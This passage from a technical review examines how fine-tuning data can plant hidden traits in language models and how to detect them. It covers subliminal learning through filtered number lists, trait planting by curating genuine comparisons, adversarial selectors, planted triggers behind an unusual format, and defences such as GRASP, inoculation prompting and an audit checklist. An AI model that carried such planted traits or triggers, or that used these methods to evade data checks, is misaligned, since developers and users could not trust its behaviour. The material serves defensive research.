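The model seems to have learned from the good examples when to misbehave, much as large models seem to keep junk separate from ordinary text during pretraining.

Training on good data afterwards has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment on standard questions to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 helpful conversations and also reduced it to near zero on standard questions, but the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, with the coding prompt. That rate is still small, but it shows that testing only on standard questions can miss remaining misalignment.

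### Traits that pass through a filter

Removing every training example that shows an unwanted trait may not stop a model from learning the trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is told that it loves cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining lists names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before.

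To find out what carries the preference, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random, preserving only the teacher's overall number frequencies. These lists still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models. They transferred 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more there.

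A skew of this kind cannot be detected in a single example. Suppose a number should make up 1% of the data and the teacher raises its share to 1.1%. A list of ten numbers is too short to show the difference, but across 100,000 numbers the excess is 3.2 standard errors. A filter that rejects words and accepts all numbers does not change the skew.

The original study found that the effect depended on the teacher and student being the same model. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides, quotes the study's example of GPT-4.1 nano passing traits to a copy of itself but not to Qwen2.5. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. Tang and colleagues did find some transfer, using many more training runs and counting those in which a student favoured the target animal more than every control student did.

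| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models therefore exists but is usually slight.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the training method and the prompt. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The effect peaked at an intermediate number of added parameters and vanished when they trained all the model's parameters instead. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from training, and in 12.9% without it. They conclude that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA settings. Tang and colleagues obtained it while training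 all of a Pythia model's parameters, so LoRA isn't necessary, but the sensitivity to context may well hold more widely. A developer who tests a student only under a new prompt could miss the trait.

### Planting a trait with genuine examples

In subliminal learning, a biased teacher writes the data, but *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows that selecting from an ordinary set of comparisons can have a similar effect. The method ranks the comparisons by how far each one leans towards a target behaviour and keeps those that lean most. Depending on the target, models trained on the selected subsets favoured a particular animal, took on the persona of an evil ruler, or answered in Spanish even though the data contained no Spanish. The effects also appeared in model families other than the one used for ranking.

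According to lecture notes on Syla and Li (2026), the experimenters removed examples directly related to the target, leaving many comparisons that were each faintly connected to it. The explanation is that these connections add up during training.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same method to choose 25,000 of 740,000 comparisons, and training on them increased sycophancy or misalignment relative to a random subset. To see how much selection contributes, suppose that each comparison shifts a trait by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shifts in a random subset of 25,000 nearly cancel, leaving a total of around 158 in one direction or the other. The 25,000 largest shifts average 2.2 each and total about 55,600, roughly 350 times as much. Real training doesn't simply add up shifts, but the calculation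 shows why a large pool gives a curator so much power.

Fact-checking wouldn't reveal this, since every answer may be accurate and every recorded preference real. Tabulating acceptance rates by the right trait would reveal it, but someone would have to think of checking that trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues add that the method may work less well on ordinary SFT data, which tend to be less varied than preference comparisons.

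### Honest selection over many rounds

Outsiders gain influence when a developer retrains a model on outputs that users have selected. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for a prompt, and the ones users pick can end up in the next model's training data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that under repeated honest selection, the model converges on the highest-reward outputs it could already produce, and all others disappear. If users choose one picture out of four, no kind of picture can become more than four times as common in a single round, so offering fewer options slows the process.

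They tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures and retrained the model on a selected 2,500. When selection favoured pictures that a classifier labelled as airplanes, airplanes came to dominate the output. When it favoured pictures the classifier was confident about, whatever their class, the class proportions still grew increasingly unequal, because confidence differed between classes. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

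Users' tastes may also change in response to what the model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to this case and identifies preference drift and loss of diversity as risks. Even without an attacker, selection could then move away from what users originally wanted.

### Corrupted selection

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add dishonest selectors, such as people whom a rival company pays to choose bad outputs. Let $\phi$ be their share of all selectors, $r$ the honest users' reward and $\tilde r$ the reward that describes the dishonest choices. If selectors have many outputs to choose from, one round of retraining gives

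$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right].$$

Wei and Zhang prove that honest users' average reward, measured as $e^r$, keeps rising if $e^r$ and $e^{\tilde r}$ are positively correlated among the model's outputs. The guarantee fails if the correlation is negative. Careless or eccentric selectors therefore do little harm if they mostly agree with everyone else.

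The formula can also be used to calculate how many dishonest selectors it takes to eliminate good outputs. As an example that is not in their paper, suppose outputs are either good or bad, honest users favour good ones by a factor of $m$, and a fraction $\phi$ of users are dishonest and always pick bad ones. The share of good outputs then settles at $1 - \phi\,m/(m-1)$, or at zero if that is negative.

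| Dishonest selectors | Good kind's final share, $m = 2$ | Good kind's final share, $m = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 45% |
| 20% | 60% | 0% |

With a factor of 1.1, honest users choose the good kind in about 52% of direct comparisons. When their preference is this weak, a few determined voters can decide the outcome, so minor features of style should be much easier to corrupt than obvious differences in quality.

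In their main experiment, Wei and Zhang assumed that users ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. The generator produced 50,000 pictures per round, and a reward model fitted to users' comparisons selected 25,000 for retraining. The attack reversed 20% of the comparisons. With honest comparisons, airplanes became more common. When the attackers chose which comparisons to reverse, the model ended up producing mostly pictures from the classes users liked least, and the average reward fell with each round. After the first round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack.

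The attack is effective because of how its targets are chosen. Reversing a random 20% did less damage, and the results varied widely between runs. In theory, random changes can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. For example, if users prefer one output 62% of the time, reversing 20% at random lowers the recorded figure to 57%.

Mixing in real data pulled the classes back towards their proportions in that data, but not towards what users preferred, so it did not solve the problem. Suppose that real data contain good and bad outputs equally often and that corrupted selection doubles the odds of a bad one each round. Without real data, bad outputs take over completely. If half the training data are real, they settle at 64%, and if 90% are real, at 52%. Honest selection of the same strength would leave good outputs at the same percentages. Real data weaken both honest and corrupted selection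 because they contain no information about which selectors to trust.

These experiments used image generators and an artificial order of preference, and the theory assumes that every round of training reaches its optimum. They show that the attack is possible, but not how well it would work on a commercial language model.

### Weighting and a few planted examples

Even in plain SFT, a few planted examples can change a model's behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless personal answers, all in an unusual format, that together matched Hitler's biography. When a prompt used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Any claim about how iw-SFT or DFT would change such a result is again inferred from their formulas, not measured.

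Suppose an attacker adds a phrase to 1% of the training answers, and the starting model, which is also the reference model, would write that phrase 0.01% of the time.

| Method, under idealised training | Answers with the phrase |
|---|---|
| SFT | 1% |
| iw-SFT, after one update of the weights | 51% |
| iw-SFT, after two updates | 99% |
| iw-SFT with smoothing of $k = 0.1$, in the limit | 1.7% |
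| Weights from a frozen model | 0.0001% |

iw-SFT amplifies the phrase because the reference model didn't write the planted answers. After the first round the model writes the phrase 100 times as often as the reference, so those answers get a weight of 100. The smoothing that Qin and Springenberg used for their language model would prevent nearly all of this. Frozen confidence weights almost eliminate the phrase, as they do any feature that the starting model rarely produces, and DFT should also suppress it.

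That protection may fail if the planted answers appear only after a trigger, such as an unusual format, because the data then contain no other answers for that context. DFT would learn the planted answers slowly at first but could still learn them fully. Confidence weights also offer little defence against a hostile curator who selects genuine, fluent answers, and may even strengthen a planted character that the model knows well from pretraining.

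### Defences

The figures in this part are calculations from the worked examples and not measurements.

A provenance record lists each example's source, the model and prompt that produced it, and who or what accepted it. For subliminal learning, checking this record is more useful than reading the examples, because developers can use it to identify a biased teacher even when they can't detect the bias in the number sequences it generated. They can then discard that teacher's data or train a student from a different model family, which usually weakens the transfer. As with other spurious patterns, they should discard the data before training. Records should also cover rejected examples, because developers can't calculate acceptance rates without them.

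A hostile curator could keep honest records of genuine examples. An independent party with access to the whole pool can train one model on the curator's subset and another on a random subset of the same size, then compare them on unrelated questions. Given the results on dilution, the comparison should also include prompts that resemble the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* presents a tool that recovers a written description of a hidden trait from data that carries it, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents subliminal transfer without harming task performance.

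Using several independent selectors reduces the effect of corrupted judgements. If each of three selectors has a 20% chance of being dishonest, and the developer follows the majority, dishonest selectors control about 10% of decisions. The benefit disappears if one group controls all three, and it shrinks if the selectors are language models that tend to make the same choices. Filtering out unusual selectors is riskier. Wei and Zhang point out that it can remove minorities' genuine preferences, and their attack limits how far corrupted preferences depart from honest ones to avoid detection.

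Developers can also limit how much any one source contributes. If a single attacker can supply at most 2% of the selections, the good kind of output in the earlier example keeps a final share of 96% when honest users clearly prefer it, and 78% when they barely prefer it. The limit has to apply to people or organisations rather than accounts, because an attacker can open many accounts.

With importance weights, the limit should apply to a source's total weight after every update, not just to its number of examples. In the planted-phrase example, the attacker supplied 1% of the answers, but one update gave those answers about half of the total weight. Limiting that source to 1% of the weight would keep the phrase at 1%.

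## Detecting features that training has amplified

A feature can become more common at several stages of fine-tuning. Filtering may keep examples with the feature at a higher rate than other examples, importance weights may increase their share of the training signal, and the model may then produce the feature more often than it appears in the weighted data. Checking only the finished model can show that a feature is too common but not which stage caused it, so developers need to count the same features at each stage.

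### Counts before training

The easiest check is to compare how often each suspect feature appears in the pool before and after filtering. In the worked example, filtering raises the share of long answers from 50% to 65%, and so raises their odds from 1 to 1.86. Repeating the count separately for correct and wrong answers is useful because the filter also lowered the share of long answers that were correct.

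For comparison data, the equivalent count is how often people chose the answer with the feature when only one of the two answers had it. A partial-input test on classification data can show that an artefact exists before anyone knows what it is.

These counts don't show whether a feature is spurious, because a filter that removes wrong answers also removes features that usually occur with them. They also leave out any feature that isn't on the list.

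### Features that nobody listed

Sparse autoencoders can help identify additions to the list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a long series of numbers, such as a model's internal activations, as a combination of a few features from a larger dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used this method to study seven sets of comparisons. They turned each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's, and trained an autoencoder on the differences. For each dataset, the autoencoder learned 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model then read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described what distinguished the two answers. To check the description,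 a second model used it to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped the feature if the labels didn't correlate with its actual values. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length fixed.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by chatbot users) | Refuses the request | −31 |
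| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The result for sustainability is probably a spurious correlation. Three quarters of the annotators were politically left-leaning or in the centre, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the user's request. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

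Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but users had voted for the unsafe alternative. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. This raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), with no clear loss on other tests.

The features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting people's choices. They also matched 60.4% of annotators' written reasons, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. These results are good for a method that starts with no hypotheses, but much remains unexplained.

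The autoencoder can find only differences between the two answers. If both answers in every pair flatter the user, it will not detect flattery as a feature, although a model trained on the chosen answers could still learn it. The researchers also removed mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. Developers who filter answers could use the same method to compare accepted and rejected answers to the same prompt.

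Other papers build sparse features into the reward model itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose scores can be traced to a few nameable features. In *SparseRM* (2025), the most prominent features for judging truthfulness included one for untrue remarks and one for jokes and pranks. A reward model could use the second as a shortcut and miss false answers that are written seriously.

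### Which features preference training strengthens

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used sparse features to study training. They froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small adapter that turned features up or down to satisfy a preference objective. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the adapter raised the share of active features that concerned style and formatting by 155% and lowered the share that concerned honesty, safety and ethics by 44%.

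Switching off the adapter's adjustments to one category of features at a time showed how much each category contributed to the reduction in loss. The full adapter reduced the loss from 6.99 to 2.58. Without the style adjustments the loss was 5.12, so they accounted for over half of the improvement. Without the adjustments to honesty, safety and ethics it was 2.63, so they accounted for about 1%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the shares were 21% and 6%.

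This suggests that the objective rewards presentation more than substance, but the adapter only imperfectly approximates ordinary training. The adapter reduced the larger model's score on school mathematics from 75.7% to zero, whereas the score was 77.8% after ordinary preference training.

### Logging the weights during training

iw-SFT and similar methods change their weights as training proceeds. At every update, a developer can log the effective sample size and the weighted frequency of each listed feature,

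$$\hat f_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the feature and 0 otherwise. The worked example shows why both numbers are needed.

| Weights on the 500 kept answers | Effective sample size | Long answers' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, as in plain SFT | 500 | 65% |
| Designed to make half of the answers long | 427 | 50% |
| iw-SFT, second round | 444 | 72% |
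| iw-SFT, third round | 376 | 79% |

The correction, which removes the skew towards length, has almost the same effective sample size as the second round of iw-SFT, which increases it.

For DFT and other token-weighting methods, the equivalent is the share of the total weight on tokens that carry the feature. In reinforcement learning, which has no fixed dataset, one can compare answers to the same prompt and log the difference in average reward between those with the feature and those without it. These logs describe only the training signal, so they don't show any amplification that comes from how the model generalises.

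### The amplification ratio

After training, the developer samples answers from the model and counts again. If a feature has frequency $p_{\text{data}}$ in the filtered data and $p_{\text{out}}$ in the outputs, the amplification ratio is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{out}}/(1-p_{\text{out}})}{p_{\text{data}}/(1-p_{\text{data}})}.$$

If 65% of the filtered answers and 79% of the model's answers are long, the odds of a long answer are 1.86 and 3.76, and the ratio of the model's odds to the data's is about 2.0. A ratio of 1 means the feature is as common in the model's answers as in the data, and a ratio below 1 means it is less common.

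Odds make rare and common features easier to compare. A rise from 90% to 99% is only 9 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by 11, because the share of answers without the feature falls from 10% to 1%. The total change in odds is also the product of the changes at each stage, so it can be divided among the stages.

| Stage | Long answers | Odds | Factor from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
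| Pool | 50% | 1.00 | |
| Filtered set | 65% | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Weighted set, third round of iw-SFT | 79% | 3.76 | 2.0 |
| Model outputs | 79% | 3.76 | 1.0 |

Here the weights account for all the amplification after filtering. If plain SFT had produced the same outputs, the weighted set would still be 65% long examples, and the factor of 2.0 would appear in the last row. The cause would then be how the model learned, and changing the weights might not be the best fix. The first factor also matters, because a model with a ratio of 1 would still have the filter's preference for length.

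In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report a small case of amplification in a real model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. On general prompts, the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. But the test prompts differed from the training prompts, and that difference alone can change how often a feature appears. A fair comparison would use held-out prompts of the same kind as the training data. It would also test the model before fine-tuning, since it may already have tended to answer in Spanish.

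Small samples make the ratio unreliable. With 500 filtered answers and 500 outputs, a measured ratio of 2.0 has a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.7. With 50 of each, the interval is 0.8 to 5.0, so there may have been no amplification. The ratio is undefined when every filtered answer has the feature or none does.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI had to trace an amplified habit after its models were in use. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. The overall rate would not have shown this difference, so it helps to count separately for each setting in which people use the model.

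OpenAI then compared rewards for different outputs for the same problem. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The habit had also spread to responses without that personality.

*Where the goblins came from* reports that OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions of creatures rose again. Logging the reward gap for unusual words during training might have caught the problem a model generation earlier.

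### Paired prompts

The amplification ratio applies to features of a model's output. To test whether a model uses a feature of its input, one can change only that feature in the prompt. For example, one could add a neutral remark about the ambiance to 100 restaurant reviews and compare the model's ratings with and without it.

Only the pairs in which the rating changes show the direction of the effect. If 20 ratings go up and five go down, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. The main difficulty is changing only one thing. A language model asked to add a remark may also polish the prose, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write both versions in their tests of reward models. Paired prompts also miss any shortcut whose cue appears in none of the pairs.

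### GRASP

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* presents GRASP ("gradient projection of associated spurious patterns"), a method that looks for an unintended trait in the change to the model's parameters instead of in its answers.

The method rests on a causal account of curation, in which the curator's intent ties a task to a persona or slant that is unrelated to it elsewhere. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* then treats a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a mixture over the personas $p$ that the model could adopt:

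$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x).$$

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the persona in the data, even on prompts unrelated to the task. If a malicious persona's probability rises from almost zero to 5% on every prompt, about 5% of all answers will be in that persona. This would explain why training on insecure code affects answers about history or relationships.

GRASP begins with an ordinary LoRA fine-tune. For each parameter matrix, the total change $\Delta W$ is roughly a sum of contributions from individual examples, and the paper splits each contribution $g_i$ into a trait part and a task part:

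$$\Delta W \propto \sum_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \alpha_i\,u_S v_S^{\top} + g_i^{T}.$$

The vector $v_S$ is the pattern of activity that triggers the trait, $u_S$ is the change that the trait makes to the output, and $\alpha_i$ is the trait's strength in example $i$. The contributions to the trait add up because they all point in the same direction, while the contributions to a varied task point in many directions. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of such input–output pairs in order of strength. The strongest pair, the top singular direction, should therefore be the trait.

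This works under three assumptions:

1. The trait is coherent, so every example pushes the parameters the same way and only the strength varies.
2. The task is complex enough to spread over many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, memory errors and passwords stored in the code.
3. The link between trait and task surprises the pretrained model, so learning it takes a large change.

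If they hold, the paper proves a lower bound on how closely the top singular direction matches the trait. Write $m$ for the match, which is 1 if both the input and output patterns agree perfectly and 0 if either is unrelated. Then

$$m \ge 1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{r}}\cdot\frac{t}{s} - \text{(a term that vanishes with more data)},$$

where $t$ is the size of the average task contribution, $r$ the number of directions it covers and $s$ the average strength of the trait. Suppose that the trait is three times as strong as the task. If the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.87, but if it covers only one, the guarantee falls to 0.33.

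The third assumption limits what GRASP can detect. A pretrained model can already produce long answers and polite openings, so training it to produce more of them may change the model only slightly. iw-SFT can amplify such features strongly, but they might never become the top direction. GRASP is better suited to traits that the original model rarely showed.

### Removing a direction to see what it did

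Every matrix has a top singular direction, so finding one doesn't show that training has amplified a feature. The quantities in the bound can't be measured without already knowing the trait. In two of the paper's experiments, the first direction was stronger than the second, on average by a factor of 2.3 in one and 2.8 in the other. Such a gap fits the theory, but an unusually uniform task could also produce one.

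The more informative step is to train again without that direction. GRASP discards the first fine-tune, keeps its top directions $u$ and $v$, and starts over. At each step it removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along them:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}.$$

The model keeps whatever it represented along this direction before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can't add to it. If the unwanted trait disappears and task performance stays the same, the direction probably represented the trait. A collapse in task performance means the direction probably represented information needed for the task.

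The largest experiment fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code. The task was to write vulnerable code, and the unmodified model scored 39.9.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, principal components | not reported | 0.5% | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | not reported | 2.4% | 87.3 |
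| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, two passes | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3 |

GRASP reduced measured misalignment from 59.1% to zero and kept nearly all of the task performance. That drop exaggerates the effect because most of the answers counted in the 59.1% were incoherent, so 4.0% is a more meaningful starting point. The test used 800 answers, so the true rate after GRASP could still be up to about 0.4%.

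In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. A third experiment used finance posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics by 0.137, and GRASP cut the rise to 0.061. The model's score for financial substance fell from 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

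This evidence has two gaps. The paper's causal account relies partly on the control that put insecure code in a teaching context, and that context protected models less than it first seemed to. GRASP's zero was measured on standard questions, so the method still needs testing on prompts that resemble the training data. A further check would be to project out the second direction, or a random one, and confirm that the trait survives.

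GRASP also depends on someone noticing the trait. It finds a direction without labels, but the researchers knew to test for misalignment and political slant. To find an unknown trait, one could look for systematic differences between the two fine-tuned models' answers to a broad set of prompts, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder.

### Concept ablation

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) finds the directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts someone has labelled as undesirable, and removes them throughout training. This deletes the concepts themselves, even where the task has a legitimate use for them, whereas GRASP only blocks new reliance on them. That may explain concept ablation's lower task scores in the table, but those scores appear to come from an earlier publication, so other differences in training could also matter.

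The medical experiment gives a closer comparison because every method used GRASP's own directions. Removing these directions from the activations during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.5% for GRASP, but the resulting model followed the style of the training data better, scoring 2.85 out of 5 against GRASP's 2.28. Removing the directions only at inference gave the lowest misalignment, 0.3%, but the model refused 65 of 800 prompts and its style score fell to 1.18.

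### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction describing the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then removes it after training. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish and hardly ever in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misalignment after training on insecure code and on two other datasets.

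Tan and colleagues suggest that a trait is no longer surprising once the prompt has described it, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This explanation fits GRASP's third assumption.

This also makes inoculation a useful test for a suspected trait. On the insecure-code data, prompts that described the bad behaviour worked, while a similar prompt that mentioned only writing code did not. A developer could therefore train once with a prompt that names the trait and once with a matched control prompt. If only the first reduces the trait, the description is probably accurate. The method can only test traits the developer already suspects, and small changes in wording can alter the result.

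When inoculation is used as a repair, it often hides the trait instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the models then almost never gave their name as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates. In another experiment, the exact inoculation prompt produced 21.6% misaligned answers after training on another model's outputs, and still produced 11.6% after training on the model's own outputs.

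*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token in place of an ordinary description. Every tested cue that contained the token raised misalignment, and negating the prompt often did not prevent this.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which prompts bring a suppressed trait back. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% when told to be malicious. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activations just before it answered and compared them with the activations on its training examples. The similarity between activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity between prompt texts. When the suppressed trait was writing in capitals,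 the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text.

An auditor with access to the model could therefore rank many candidate prompts this way and test the most similar first. The evidence covers two behaviours in two Qwen models, and it doesn't show that the similarity causes the misalignment.

### Confident mistakes

Some checks for wrong answers rely on the model's confidence, flagging an answer if the model gives it a low probability or if repeated attempts disagree. These checks can miss errors caused by a shortcut because the model may apply the shortcut with complete confidence.

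*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models on biographies of 20,000 invented people, which gave each person's birth city, university, employer and other facts. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined a given fact; otherwise the fact was random. The researchers then asked the models about people who were not in the training data.

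Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. With $\rho = 0$, a model that has learned the data well gives any city a probability of about 1% for an unknown person, so a threshold of 50% flags every guess. With $\rho = 0.9$, the model gives the city associated with the surname a probability of about 90%, so the same threshold flags nothing, even when the person was born elsewhere.

Similarly, in the experiment, some detectors worked well at $\rho = 0$ but became much worse as $\rho$ approached 1, including methods based on the model's internal activations and methods based on its output probabilities. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

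Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on factual questions in GPT-5 and three other models, all now old. They measured how often the subject of the question and the subject of the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The greater this overlap, the more confident and consistent the models were. The researchers could run the full set of detectors on only two of the models, and in those, most detectors did barely better than chance when overlap was highest. Overlap is only a rough measure of a spurious correlation, since related subjects often appear together for good reasons.

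They also prove a result for a simplified model in which the label follows a pattern 99% of the time in one region of the inputs and is random elsewhere. Labels are +1 or −1, so the average label in the patterned region is 0.98 or −0.98. A predictor that fits the training data and also generalises will give values close to these on new inputs in that region. Its guesses there will therefore pass any fixed confidence threshold below 0.98, whether they are right or wrong. A predictor that only memorised its training examples would be easy to check, but it would not generalise.

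Paired prompts don't have this weakness. If changing only an unknown person's surname changes the birth city in the answer, the model is using the surname, however confident it is. Measuring accuracy separately on people with misleading surnames would show how much harm that does.

### A minimal audit

The following steps need one extra fine-tuning run, or three if step 7 is necessary.

1. Save the whole pool with the filter's verdicts, including the rejected answers, and draw a random subset of the same size as the filtered set.
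2. List the suspect features before looking at any results. Start with length, formatting, hedging, agreement with the user, topic and source, and add features that a sparse autoencoder proposes. For each one, write down why it would or wouldn't make an answer better.
3. Count each feature in the pool and the filtered set, and count it separately for correct and wrong answers where possible. For comparisons, count chosen and rejected answers.
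4. During training, log the effective sample size and the weighted frequency of each feature at every update of the weights. Decide in advance how large a change should stop the run.
5. Sample at least 500 answers each from the starting model, the fine-tuned model and a model trained on the random subset. Use the same prompts for all three, and include ordinary prompts, unrelated ones and ones that resemble the training data.
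6. Calculate the amplification ratio and its interval for each feature. Use paired prompts for features that the model might rely on when reading, and don't accept high confidence as evidence that an answer is right.
7. If the model has changed in a way that no listed feature explains, retrain it without the top singular direction of the update, and once more without a random direction as a control.
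8. After any repair, sample new answers from the repaired model and count all the features again.
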